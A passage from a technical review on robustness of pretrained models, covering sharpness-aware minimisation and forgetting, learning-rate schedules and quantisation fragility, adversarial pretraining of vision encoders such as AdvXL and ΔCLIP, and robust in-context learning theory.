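| Loss after a move of length 0.1 | 2.93 | 2.955 |

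The sharp model is still better if fine-tuning moves the weights by less than about 0.14. Beyond that distance, the flat model is better, and its advantage grows with the square of the distance.

Curvature affects the loss only in the direction the weights move. Random noise of standard deviation $s$ on every weight raises the loss by about $\frac{1}{2}s^2\,\text{Tr}(H)$, where the trace $\text{Tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. But fine-tuning may move the weights in directions that are much more curved than average, and developers usually do not know during pretraining which directions those will be.

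Watts and colleagues compared the approximation with actual forgetting in models with 60 million parameters. It usually overestimated forgetting, especially after long pretraining or with a high fine-tuning learning rate. They treat it as a rough upper limit, which is loose for large changes in the weights.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, tries to find flat regions directly. Ordinary training minimises the loss at the current weights. SAM minimises the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ of them:

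$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

This has the same form as adversarial training, with a perturbation of the weights in place of one of the inputs. Solving the inner problem exactly would be far too slow, so each training step makes do with a single move uphill. It then computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights:

$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|_2}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

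where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The second gradient roughly doubles the cost of a step.

A network with two weights shows why this leads to flatter regions. It outputs $abx$ for an input $x$, and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$. Every pair with $ab = 1$ has zero loss, but the largest curvature there is $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 at $(1, 1)$ and about 16 at $(4, 0.25)$.

Suppose training has reached the sharp point and noise makes $b$ bounce between 0.26 and 0.24. The ordinary gradient with respect to $a$ is 0.0104 at $b = 0.26$ and $-0.0096$ at $b = 0.24$, so they almost cancel and $a$ stays near 4. With $\rho = 0.05$, SAM's corresponding gradients are 0.0746 and $-0.0457$. Their average is positive, so $a$ gradually falls towards the flatter solutions.

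### Less forgetting from a slightly weaker model

Watts and colleagues pretrained language models of 20 to 150 million parameters with SAM and with AdamW, the standard optimiser, and fine-tuned them on five datasets. They compared forgetting at equal fine-tuning loss, because a model can forget less simply by learning less. In the main example, they pretrained a 60-million-parameter model on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned it on StarCoder, a dataset of computer code. Fine-tuning raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 with AdamW and 0.1 with SAM, an 80% reduction in forgetting. The gain was smallest on Tülu-3, a set of instructions and answers, probably because it resembles the pretraining text most.

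Models pretrained with SAM forgot less than those pretrained with AdamW, even when the team compared models with equal pretraining loss. The team made this comparison because SAM's starting models had a similar or slightly worse pretraining loss, which could have meant that SAM trains more slowly and stops before the fragile stage. The team also tuned the learning rate for AdamW and reused it for SAM, which if anything favours AdamW.

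When the team used SAM for only the last 10% of pretraining, while the learning rate was falling, they kept much of its benefit with about 10% more computation.

They then tried this late-stage recipe on OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They continued training for 50 billion tokens on selected data (mid-training), once with AdamW and once with SAM. The AdamW model averaged 43.2 on ten benchmarks and the SAM model 42.9. After fine-tuning on the mathematics dataset MetaMath, the SAM model's average had dropped 31% less than the AdamW model's. It dropped 22% less after fine-tuning on StackMathQA, also a mathematics dataset, and 35% less after Tülu-3. They measured both models' drops from the AdamW model's higher starting score of 43.2, which slightly understates SAM's advantage.

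The result for MusicPile, a collection of texts about music, is unclear. Watts and colleagues write in their results section that SAM reduced forgetting on all four fine-tuning datasets, but in their conclusion that it did not on MusicPile. The appendix has a plot of the MusicPile results but no numbers that would resolve the contradiction.

Quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer digits, tests weight sensitivity without fine-tuning. With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values, usually with a scale shared by a small group of weights. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2. This change is more like noise than like fine-tuning because it isn't aimed at improving performance on a particular task.

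Under 4-bit quantisation, the SAM version of OLMo-2-1B lost 40% less performance than the AdamW version. Most of this difference came from one benchmark, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Benchmarks | AdamW | AdamW, 4-bit | SAM | SAM, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44.0 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |
| Average of the other nine | 43.1 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 41.2 |
| Average of all ten | 43.2 | 38.9 | 42.9 | 40.6 |

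Without GSM8K, SAM's reduction is about 17% by the same method. Accuracy on long calculations may be the first to degrade when the weights change, in which case GSM8K is a sensitive test and the 40% figure is informative. But the published configuration lists only one random seed, and a difference that depends so much on one benchmark needs to be replicated.

### Learning rate as a limit on curvature

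Developers can also get flatter models without SAM, by keeping the learning rate high. In a valley with loss $\frac{1}{2}h\theta^2$, the gradient is $h\theta$, and a step of gradient descent gives

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta h)\,\theta$$

The weight approaches the bottom only if $|1 - \eta h| < 1$, which requires $h < 2/\eta$. In a sharper valley, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last, and the weight leaves the valley.

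For the two-weight network, a learning rate of 0.1 allows curvature up to 20, so training can settle at $(4, 0.25)$. Raising the learning rate to 0.2 lowers the curvature limit to 10, which rules out that point but not $(1, 1)$.

In many networks, curvature grows during training until it reaches this limit and then hovers around it. Developers often lower the learning rate at the end of pretraining, known as annealing, because this reduces the pretraining loss. Annealing also raises the limit, which lets the weights settle into sharper valleys. The limit is exact only for plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss. It is only approximate for language models, which train on small random batches with optimisers that rescale the gradient.

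The experiments still fit this explanation. Watts and colleagues trained 60-million-parameter models with several peak learning rates, and higher peaks consistently led to less forgetting at equal fine-tuning loss. Damage from 4-bit quantisation kept falling as the peak rose to ten times the value that gave the best pretraining loss. Shorter annealing also reduced forgetting. Annealing over the last 20% of training gave the best pretraining loss, but annealing over the last 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the least forgetting.

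### Token count or schedule

If annealing makes models fragile, the number of training tokens may explain less of the harm from overtraining than it first seemed. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, tested this by quantising hundreds of checkpoints from public language models. The 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 trained at a constant learning rate for roughly ten trillion tokens before annealing. Its quantisation error rose early, stayed fairly level for the rest of the constant phase, then rose sharply as the learning rate fell.

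In a controlled experiment, the team trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate for up to 100 billion tokens and annealed copies of it from several points in training. All the copies ended with comparable quantisation error, however many tokens they had been trained on. The largest curvature and the trace of the Hessian also rose sharply during annealing.

Tanishq Kumar and colleagues concluded in 2024 that quantisation does more damage to models trained on more data. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues reproduced that trend with a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate falls gradually for most of the run. With a constant rate and a short decay at the end, the quantisation error grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and not at all in a 160-million-parameter one. A longer cosine run also takes more steps at low learning rates. This might explain the difference,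 and also why Springer and colleagues' small models became more sensitive when trained on more tokens, even though every run ended at a learning rate of zero.

The same problem affects one of the SAM results. Watts and colleagues found that SAM's advantage over AdamW grew as pretraining went from 12 to 192 billion tokens. But they tuned the peak learning rate for each token budget, and the tuned rate for these models fell from 0.001 to 0.0003 over that range. The lower rate may explain some of the growing fragility they saw with AdamW.

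These quantisation results may not carry over to fine-tuning, but two other studies suggest a similar pattern there. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026), SmolLM3 checkpoints forgot much more during fine-tuning if they were taken once the pretraining learning rate had begun to fall. The evidence is correlational, and Rofin and colleagues say they cannot strictly claim causality.

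*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because the study changed the learning rate schedule and kept the data the same. Yano and colleagues trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with and without annealing, then instruction-tuned each at its best learning rate. The table compares the average benchmark score of the models without annealing to that of the best annealed model in each column.

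| Model | Stages before instruction tuning | Before tuning (points) | After tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Pretraining | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion | Pretraining | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion | Pretraining and mid-training | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion | Pretraining and mid-training | −2.1 | +1.1 |

The reversal is consistent across all four cases, though a difference of 0.3 points would mean little alone. Part of the reversal could also come from the choice of benchmarks, which differ before and after tuning. Still, someone who picked a starting model by its scores before instruction tuning would have picked the wrong one each time.

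The learning-rate schedule looks like the main cause of fragility under quantisation and at least an important cause of fragility in fine-tuning. The number of training tokens may have some effect of its own, since the 160-million-parameter model's quantisation error rose slightly even at a constant learning rate.

Averaging checkpoints may give some of the benefit of annealing without the sharpness. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged checkpoints from the constant-learning-rate phase of a 160-million-parameter run. The averaged model was worse than annealed models at full precision, but better than all of them after 3-bit quantisation.

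### The size and path of the update

Forgetting depends on the fine-tuning as well as the starting model. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each. At equal training loss, models fine-tuned with higher learning rates scored lower on six tests of general ability, and their internal features had rotated further from the originals.

They found that the change in features grows roughly in proportion to the step size, while the reduction in loss grows more slowly. Suppose a step of size $\alpha$ moves the features by $\alpha$ and lowers the loss by $\alpha - \alpha^2/2$. A step of size 1 then moves the features by 2 units for each unit of loss removed, while a step of size 0.2 moves them by only about 1.1. Starting from a sharper checkpoint had much the same effect as raising the learning rate. They recommend using the smallest fine-tuning rate that doesn't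 hurt performance on the new task.

Changing the training data gradually also helps. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, moved slowly from the pretraining loss to the instruction-tuning loss instead of switching at once. Overtrained models then deteriorated less and still learned the task well. Mixing a fixed share of pretraining examples into the fine-tuning data also helped. Both methods require pretraining data or something close to it, which many users of public models lack.

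### Cheaper sharpness-aware optimisers

Two papers from October 2026 combine SAM with Muon in ways meant to avoid computing SAM's second gradient. Muon, an optimiser now popular for large language models, keeps a running average of past gradients (the momentum) as a matrix for each layer and sets all of that matrix's non-zero singular values to one, so that a few strong directions do not dominate the update.

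In *Sharpness-Aware Muon*, Zhai, Yan and Zhang (2026) use the momentum as the uphill direction, so each step needs only one gradient. They report better generalisation on standard benchmarks, which is not the same as reduced forgetting.

Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested quantisation in *Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*. Their method, SOMA, builds the perturbation from the previous step's gradient and the momentum, while FP-SOMA computes a fresh gradient, which takes more computation. MSOMA perturbs the weights against the momentum, whereas Zhai and colleagues perturb them along it, though both groups justify their choice as one that raises the loss. The table shows perplexity for Pythia-70M, a small language model, after brief further training with each optimiser.

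| Optimiser | Full precision | 4-bit | Rise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 33.60 | 37.28 | 10.96 |
| SOMA | 33.66 | 37.21 | 10.55 |
| FP-SOMA | 33.65 | 37.08 | 10.20 |
| MSOMA | 35.11 | 38.70 | 10.21 |
| AdamW | 34.03 | 37.81 | 11.12 |
| Plain gradient descent | 37.77 | 43.24 | 14.46 |

SOMA improves on Muon by 0.07 after quantisation, which is less than the variation between runs. FP-SOMA's improvement is clearer but still small. MSOMA has nearly the smallest percentage rise but ends up worse than AdamW because it started out worse. On the 124-million-parameter nanoGPT, Muon and all its sharpness-aware versions finished between 23.85 and 23.87.

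These gains are much smaller than those of Watts and colleagues, but Geetika and colleagues started from finished models and trained them for fewer than half a billion tokens, which may be too little to move the weights out of a sharp region. SOMA took only 3% longer than Muon on nanoGPT, while FP-SOMA took more than twice as long, so a longer trial of SOMA would be feasible.

### Flat weights and shifted inputs

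None of these studies tests a model on shifted inputs. The "out-of-distribution" scores in Springer et al. and Rofin et al. measure performance on tasks unrelated to the fine-tuning, such as general knowledge questions after training on conversations.

The two-weight network shows that flatness cannot guarantee robustness to a shift. The weights $(4, 0.25)$ and $(1, 1)$ give the same output for every input, so any change of scanner, style or lighting affects both networks identically, yet the first is eight times as sharp as the second. Scaling the noise to the size of each layer's weights removes this particular discrepancy, because a 10% change in $a$ then changes the output by 10% in either network. Watts and colleagues scale their noise this way, but the plain Hessian does not include this scaling.

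There is a partial connection in the first layer. If that layer computes $Wx$, changing the input by $\delta$ adds $W\delta$ to the result. Changing the weights by

$$U = \frac{W\delta\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}$$

adds exactly the same amount, because $Ux = W\delta$. A model whose loss on one image stays low under every first-layer weight change of size $\|W\delta\|/\|x\|$ will therefore also tolerate $\delta$ on that image. But $U$ is different for each image, whereas SAM looks for a single weight change that raises the average loss over a batch. An attacker who picks a separate $\delta$ for every image can do harm that no single weight change would reveal.

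Flatter pretraining is more likely to help indirectly, by preserving robustness that fine-tuning would otherwise destroy. CLIP recognises drawings largely because its pretraining data contain them, so it will probably get worse at recognising them if it forgets those data. A direct test would be to pretrain one CLIP model with SAM and one without, fine-tune both to the same ImageNet accuracy, and compare them on sketches. Even if the SAM model did better, that result would give a pathology laboratory no reason to expect a flatter encoder to cope with a scanner whose images it already handled badly before fine-tuning.

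## Adversarial training during pretraining

Adversarial training optimises a model against worst-case perturbations of its inputs, as sharpness-aware minimisation does for its weights. It is among the most reliable ways to raise robust accuracy, but it takes a lot of compute, and developers usually have to repeat it for every task. Doing it once, during pretraining, could spread that compute over all the tasks that start from the same model.

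### The inner and outer loops

Each training step has two parts:

1. With the weights fixed, the inner loop looks for the perturbation $\delta_i$ of each image that raises the loss most, usually with a few steps of projected gradient descent.
2. With the perturbations fixed, the outer step updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

For a batch of $n$ images and a learning rate $\eta$, the update is

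$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The update treats the perturbations as fixed, even though they depend on the weights. By Danskin's theorem, this gives the correct gradient if the inner loop has found the true worst case. With only a few attack steps, the gradient is approximate.

The perturbations go out of date as soon as the weights change, so every batch needs a new search. An attack of $K$ steps takes $K$ forward and backward passes, and the weight update takes one more. A training step therefore takes about $K+1$ times as much compute as usual, or four times as much with a three-step attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* cites earlier reports of 3 to 30 times the normal training time.

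A weak inner loop takes less compute, but the network can learn to exploit the attack. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to ImageNet and found that it protected networks against single-step attacks. Some of their networks did better on attacked images than on clean ones. The attack used the true label to compute the perturbation, so the network could learn to infer the label from the perturbation.

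### Which features the model keeps

*Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) uses data in which one feature equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and every other feature agrees with the label only weakly. A linear score over 20 such features shows what adversarial training changes. In this example, each of the 19 weak features has an average size of 0.05, and the weights are restricted to between 0 and 1.

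Ordinary training, which here maximises the average score in favour of the right label, gives every feature a weight of 1. The average score is then $1 + 19\times0.05 = 1.95$. An attacker who can move each feature by $\epsilon$ can lower this score by $20\epsilon$, so $\epsilon = 0.0975$, less than a tenth of the size of the strong feature, is enough to reduce it to zero.

Under attack, a feature with weight $w_j$ and average size $m_j$ contributes $w_j(m_j - \epsilon)$. Adversarial training with $\epsilon$ above 0.05 therefore sets all 19 weak weights to zero. The remaining score uses only the strong feature and withstands any $\epsilon$ below 1.

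The same classifier would fail on a task whose strong feature is in a different position. Adversarial pretraining helps across tasks only if the model can find each new task's strong features.

### Training without class labels

The inner loop needs a loss to raise, but the loss does not have to involve class labels. In CLIP-style training, the caption takes the place of the label. The attack changes the image so that it matches its own caption less well and the other captions in the batch better, and the outer step restores the match. With $L_{\text{con}}$ for CLIP's contrastive loss, the objective is

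$$\min_{\theta_{\text{image}}}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; L_{\text{con}}(\text{images}+\delta,\ \text{captions})$$

Adversarial training updates only the image encoder's weights. The text encoder is trained beforehand on clean data and stays frozen, so the caption embeddings are fixed targets. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, text encoders of three sizes gave almost identical results.

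Adversarial pretraining can also work with images without captions. SimCLR-style training teaches a model to match two copies of a picture, and an attack can perturb one copy to break the match. Minseon Kim, Jihoon Tack and Sung Ju Hwang introduced such a method in 2020. This kind of training protects whatever distinguishes one picture from another, which may include details no later task needs.

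### AdvXL

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* presents AdvXL, a method that reduces the compute needed for adversarial training on web-scale data. The model trains first for a long stage on images of 112 by 112 pixels, usually with a one-step attack, and then for a short stage on images of 224 by 224 pixels with a three-step attack.

A transformer that divides images into 16-pixel squares processes 49 squares for a small image and 196 for a large one. The first stage uses small images and a one-step attack, which needs two passes per image instead of the four a three-step attack needs, so it takes about an eighth as much compute per image. On ImageNet with a ViT-B/16, the smaller images lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 54.5% to 52.5%. Using three attack steps instead of one in the first stage made no difference to robustness.

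The second stage is essential, though, because the same model scored only 39.3% under attack without it. The stronger attack is also necessary in this stage, since replacing it with a one-step attack gave 50.6%.

The next table shows how accuracy changes with scale at a radius of 4/255. The image counts include repeats, and compute is in units of $10^{19}$ operations.

| Model | Data besides ImageNet | First-stage images (millions) | Compute | Unattacked (%) | 20-step PGD (%) |
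|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 256 | 0.5 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 256 | 1.7 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 256 | 5.7 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 | 1.7 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 | 3.4 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION, 400 million pairs | 2,560 | 8.8 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp, 1.3 billion pairs | 5,120 | 38.6 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

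On ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H more than tripled the compute and gained 0.2 points under attack. Replacing ImageNet with the larger ImageNet-21K gained 1.4 points with the same model and the same number of images processed in training, so more varied data helped without extra compute. In the last two rows, the data and the length of training change together, and in the last row the model changes too, so these rows do not show how much each change contributed.

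The billion-parameter ViT-g/14 scored 71.0% under AutoAttack and 83.9% on unattacked images. It trained on the DataComp pairs and had a third short stage at 336 by 336 pixels. A ViT-H/14 trained in the same stages scored 69.8% under attack and was equally accurate on unattacked images. The best earlier model in the comparison, a Swin-L, scored 59.6% under attack and used about a twelfth of the ViT-g/14's compute.

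The 71.0% was a record in 2024 and is higher than any score in Bunzel's leaderboard snapshot. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench also relied on extra data, using 300 million synthetic images. Synthetic images have been less useful on ImageNet. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe earlier gains there as limited and find that the training loss can oscillate and lead to overfitting.

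AdvXL also improved robustness to two kinds of attack not used in training. The ViT-g/14 was 70.4% accurate when the Euclidean length of the perturbation was limited to 2. These attacks overlap with the training attacks, since a change of length 2 spread evenly over a 336-pixel image moves each value by less than 1/255. The second test limits the sum of all changes to 75, which lets an attacker switch 75 values from 0 to 1, far outside the range used in training. Accuracy on this test was 46.7%, about 13 points higher than that of the best earlier model.

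All of these scores come from models after adaptation, because the later stages trained on ImageNet's labels. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested how general the features are. They fitted a linear map from each robust encoder's features to ordinary CLIP's, then attacked the combination in zero-shot classification at a radius of 1/255. AdvXL encoders did well on a range of datasets, while encoders whose adversarial training used only ImageNet did much worse.

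Malik and colleagues conclude that captions matter as well as scale. Their comparison cannot separate the two effects, because none of the encoders trained without captions used a dataset comparable in size to AdvXL's.

### A robust CLIP from scratch

A CLIP model that is adversarially trained from the start can classify attacked images zero-shot. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained such a model, a ViT-H/14 called ΔCLIP, on DataComp. A captioning model generated half of the training captions.

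| Stage | Image side (pixels) | Attack steps | Radius | Images (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5,120 |
| 2 | 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 |
| 3 | 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 |

Training took about four days on a cluster of Google TPU v4 chips. The team then attacked 1,000 images from each test set at a radius of 4/255, using two 100-step attacks from the AutoAttack family. OpenAI's CLIP scored zero on every set under these attacks. The table compares ΔCLIP with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and with the same type of model after adversarial training on ImageNet with TeCoA. All figures are zero-shot accuracies in percent.

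| Test set | CLIP, unattacked | ΔCLIP, unattacked | Hardened CLIP, attacked | ΔCLIP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 74.8 | 42.5 | 60.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 30.6 | 49.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.1 | 91.3 | 41.9 | 81.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 61.0 | 68.3 | 34.3 | 57.4 |
| ObjectNet | 71.7 | 63.3 | 13.1 | 42.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5 | 46.1 | 3.0 | 21.6 |
| Stanford Cars | 79.4 | 91.7 | 8.5 | 88.0 |
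| EuroSAT, satellite images | 61.4 | 37.8 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

Under attack, ΔCLIP is more accurate on renditions than CLIP is on ObjectNet or ImageNet without an attack. The two models compared under attack were adversarially trained at different stages, but ΔCLIP is also larger and learned from different data, so its 17.5-point lead on ImageNet partly reflects a stronger model.

For the same reason, the small drop in accuracy on unattacked ImageNet images understates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy. CLIPA-v2, an ordinary CLIP model of the same size built by some of the same researchers, reached 81.1% in 2023, more than six points above ΔCLIP. Part of that difference may come from CLIPA-v2's training on more image-text pairs. ΔCLIP's low score on ImageNet-A is less worrying, because an ordinary CLIP model trained on 400 million LAION pairs scores about the same (46.5%).

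ΔCLIP failed most clearly on EuroSAT. Under attack, its accuracy was below the 10% expected from guessing among the dataset's ten classes, and even without an attack it was far less accurate than ordinary CLIP. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' description of their models as competitive or far better on every dataset. Satellite images and tissue slides both look unlike most web photographs, so a laboratory should not expect robustness learned from web data to extend to its slides.

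Later adversarial training does not make up for a fragile starting model. Wang and colleagues connected image encoders to a language model to make LLaVA, a system that answers questions about images, and trained it on attacked images. This improved robustness with ΔCLIP's encoder, but the model collapsed with ordinary CLIP's encoder. In 2026, Malik and colleagues also found that adversarially training a LLaVA model with an ordinary encoder lowered accuracy both with and without attacks.

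Most other work starts from a pretrained CLIP model. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) groups methods for making CLIP robust into adversarial fine-tuning, prompt tuning and test-time defences, none of which repeats the pretraining. Malik and colleagues also reuse AdvXL's encoders rather than pretraining their own.

### Finding the strong features from clean examples

Clean in-context examples give the model no direct information about attacks on the new task. Kumano and colleagues ask whether adversarial pretraining on other tasks can make up for this.

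They study a linear transformer, which has attention layers but leaves out the softmax function that ordinary attention uses. With suitable weights, one layer gives a new input $x$ the score

$$\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} y_n x_n\Big)\cdot x$$

where $x_n$ and $y_n$ are the $N$ examples and their labels. The bracket is the average of each feature multiplied by the label, so features that agree strongly with the label get large weights.

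In the task with 20 features, the strong feature gets a weight of 1 and each weak one a weight of about 0.05. The average score is $1 + 19\times0.05^2 \approx 1.05$, and an attacker can lower it by $1.95\epsilon$. The attacker now needs an $\epsilon$ of about 0.54 to cancel it, more than five times as much as with equal weights. If a different feature is strong in the next task, the average changes with the examples, while the transformer's own weights stay the same.

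Kumano and colleagues prove that one-layer linear transformers can adapt robustly to new tasks after adversarial pretraining, unless weak features vastly outnumber strong ones. During pretraining, only the input to be classified is attacked, while the examples stay clean. Their analysis allows features of only two sizes. It also bounds the average score under attack, which does not determine how many inputs the model classifies correctly.

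### The best weights against an attacker

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) removes both restrictions for a family of tasks with normally distributed features. Each input is a random vector with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, multiplied by the label and then rotated. The rotation differs between tasks, so the transformer has to infer it from the examples.

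Suppose first that the rotation is known. A linear classifier with weights $w$, facing an attacker who can move the input by a Euclidean distance $\epsilon$, has a robust accuracy of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu\cdot w - \epsilon\|w\|_2}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the normal distribution function. The attack lowers the score by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_2$. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes nothing, so we can choose their scale freely. Setting the derivative to zero then gives

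$$\Sigma w + \frac{\epsilon}{\|w\|_2}\,w = \mu$$

Writing $\tau$ for $\epsilon/\|w\|_2$ (unrelated to CLIP's temperature), the best weights are

$$w^* = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu \qquad\text{with}\qquad \tau\,\|w^*\|_2 = \epsilon$$

No classifier of any kind does better on these tasks. Without an attacker, $\tau$ is zero, and it grows with the radius.

Take two features with $\mu = (1,\ 0.1)$ and $\Sigma = \text{diag}(1,\ 0.01)$. The first has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Each feature alone is equally informative. Without an attacker, the best weights are

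$$\left(\frac{1}{1},\ \frac{0.1}{0.01}\right) = (1,\ 10)$$

At $\tau = 1$, they are

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+1},\ \frac{0.1}{0.01+1}\right) \approx (0.5,\ 0.099)$$

The length of this second vector is about 0.51, so the radius is also about 0.51. An attacker with this radius can shift the second feature by five times its mean, but the first by only half its mean. The best classifier therefore moves its reliance to the first feature. The formulas give these accuracies:

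| Weights | Unattacked (%) | Attacked at radius 0.51 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,\ 10)$ | 92.1 | 1.4 |
| $(0.5,\ 0.099)$ | 84.6 | 69.1 |

The best defence at this radius unavoidably loses 7.5 points on unattacked inputs, however well it is trained, because the second feature is useful only when nobody is tampering with it.

### How close a trained transformer gets

Depth determines which weights a linear transformer can form. One layer can recover the direction $\mu$ from the examples. A second layer adds $\Sigma\mu$, which is $(1,\ 0.001)$ in the example, and a suitable mixture of the two gives the best weights:

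$$0.995\,\mu - 0.495\,\Sigma\mu \approx (0.5,\ 0.099)$$

In general, it is enough to have as many layers as there are distinct variances among the directions in which $\mu$ is not zero. Here that number is two. The second layer adds very little, since $\mu$ alone gives a robust accuracy of 69.07%, against 69.15% for the best weights.

For a deep enough linear transformer, Kumano proves three results about the excess error, meaning the robust error beyond the lowest that any classifier could achieve:

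- Some fixed setting of the transformer's weights has an excess error of order $1/N$ on every task in the family, where $N$ is the number of clean examples.
- Adversarial pretraining on $T$ tasks finds weights with an excess error of order $1/\sqrt{T} + 1/N$. Both numbers have to grow for this bound to reach zero.
- Ordinary pretraining leaves a fixed excess error under attack, even with unlimited tasks and examples, whenever $\mu$ involves two or more distinct variances.

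In the two-feature example, an ordinarily trained transformer with unlimited data would use the direction $(1,\ 10)$ and have an excess error of about 68 percentage points at radius 0.51. The first two results hold with high probability, but their constants are unknown, so they cannot be used to calculate how many examples a real task needs.

Kumano's simulations with 100 features show the same difference. The transformers had ten layers and were trained on 1,000 tasks. The table gives their percentage accuracy without and with an attack.

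| Examples per task | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6 / 63.5 | 84.8 / 67.8 |
| 100 | 98.0 / 45.1 | 93.6 / 76.6 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 / 45.1 | 94.0 / 77.6 |

More examples made the ordinary transformer more accurate on unattacked inputs and apparently less robust, although its accuracy under attack varied widely between runs. A likely reason is that better estimates let it rely more on low-variance features, which are the easiest to attack.

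Robust adaptation also needs more examples. Kumano shows a case with $d$ features where one example is enough to get within a fixed distance of the best unattacked error, but getting equally close to the best robust error takes a number of examples that grows like $\sqrt{d}$. This is a problem for a pathologist who wants to show a model only four labelled patches.

The tasks are "unseen" only in a limited sense, because they all share the same $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ and differ only by a rotation. The proofs also require linear attention and normally distributed data, and the attacker cannot change the examples. The analysis of whether gradient-based training reaches the optimum covers only a two-layer case in which most weights stay fixed.

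Kumano therefore also tested six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention on real images. In each task, the model had to distinguish two classes that were both absent from pretraining, using 50 clean examples of each.

| Dataset | Training | Unattacked (%) | Attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | Ordinary | 77.4 | 27.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 67.0 | 52.8 |
| Caltech-256 | Ordinary | 78.0 | 23.8 |
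| Caltech-256 | Adversarial | 74.6 | 62.4 |

The gain under attack is large on both datasets, though 52.8% is barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. The adversarial models started from the ordinary ones, so they also had more training in total. The transformers received each image reduced to 512 numbers by principal component analysis, a linear method that keeps the directions in which the images vary most. The experiment shows that the effect does not depend on linear attention or normally distributed data, but it does not test anything close to a web-scale encoder.

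## Hardening an encoder that is already trained

ΔCLIP's adversarial pretraining went through nearly 5.8 billion images, counting repeats. It takes much less compute to fine-tune a finished encoder briefly on attacked images and release the result as a new starting model. FARE, one such method, makes only two passes through ImageNet, about 2.6 million images in total. Most of this work uses CLIP, and most of it builds on either FARE or an earlier method, TeCoA.

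### TeCoA and FARE

TeCoA, which Chengzhi Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains CLIP's image encoder to classify attacked images correctly. It uses a labelled dataset such as ImageNet and the same class embeddings as zero-shot classification, with the text encoder frozen. Let $h_\theta$ be the image encoder and $T_j$ the embedding of class $j$. Leaving out the temperature, TeCoA solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} -\log\frac{\exp\big(h_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\cdot T_{y_i}\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(h_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\cdot T_j\big)}$$

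FARE, which Christian Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in *Robust CLIP* (2024), uses no text and no labels. It keeps a frozen copy $h_0$ of the original encoder and pulls the features of each attacked image towards the features that $h_0$ gives the clean image:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \big\|h_\theta(x_i+\delta_i) - h_0(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

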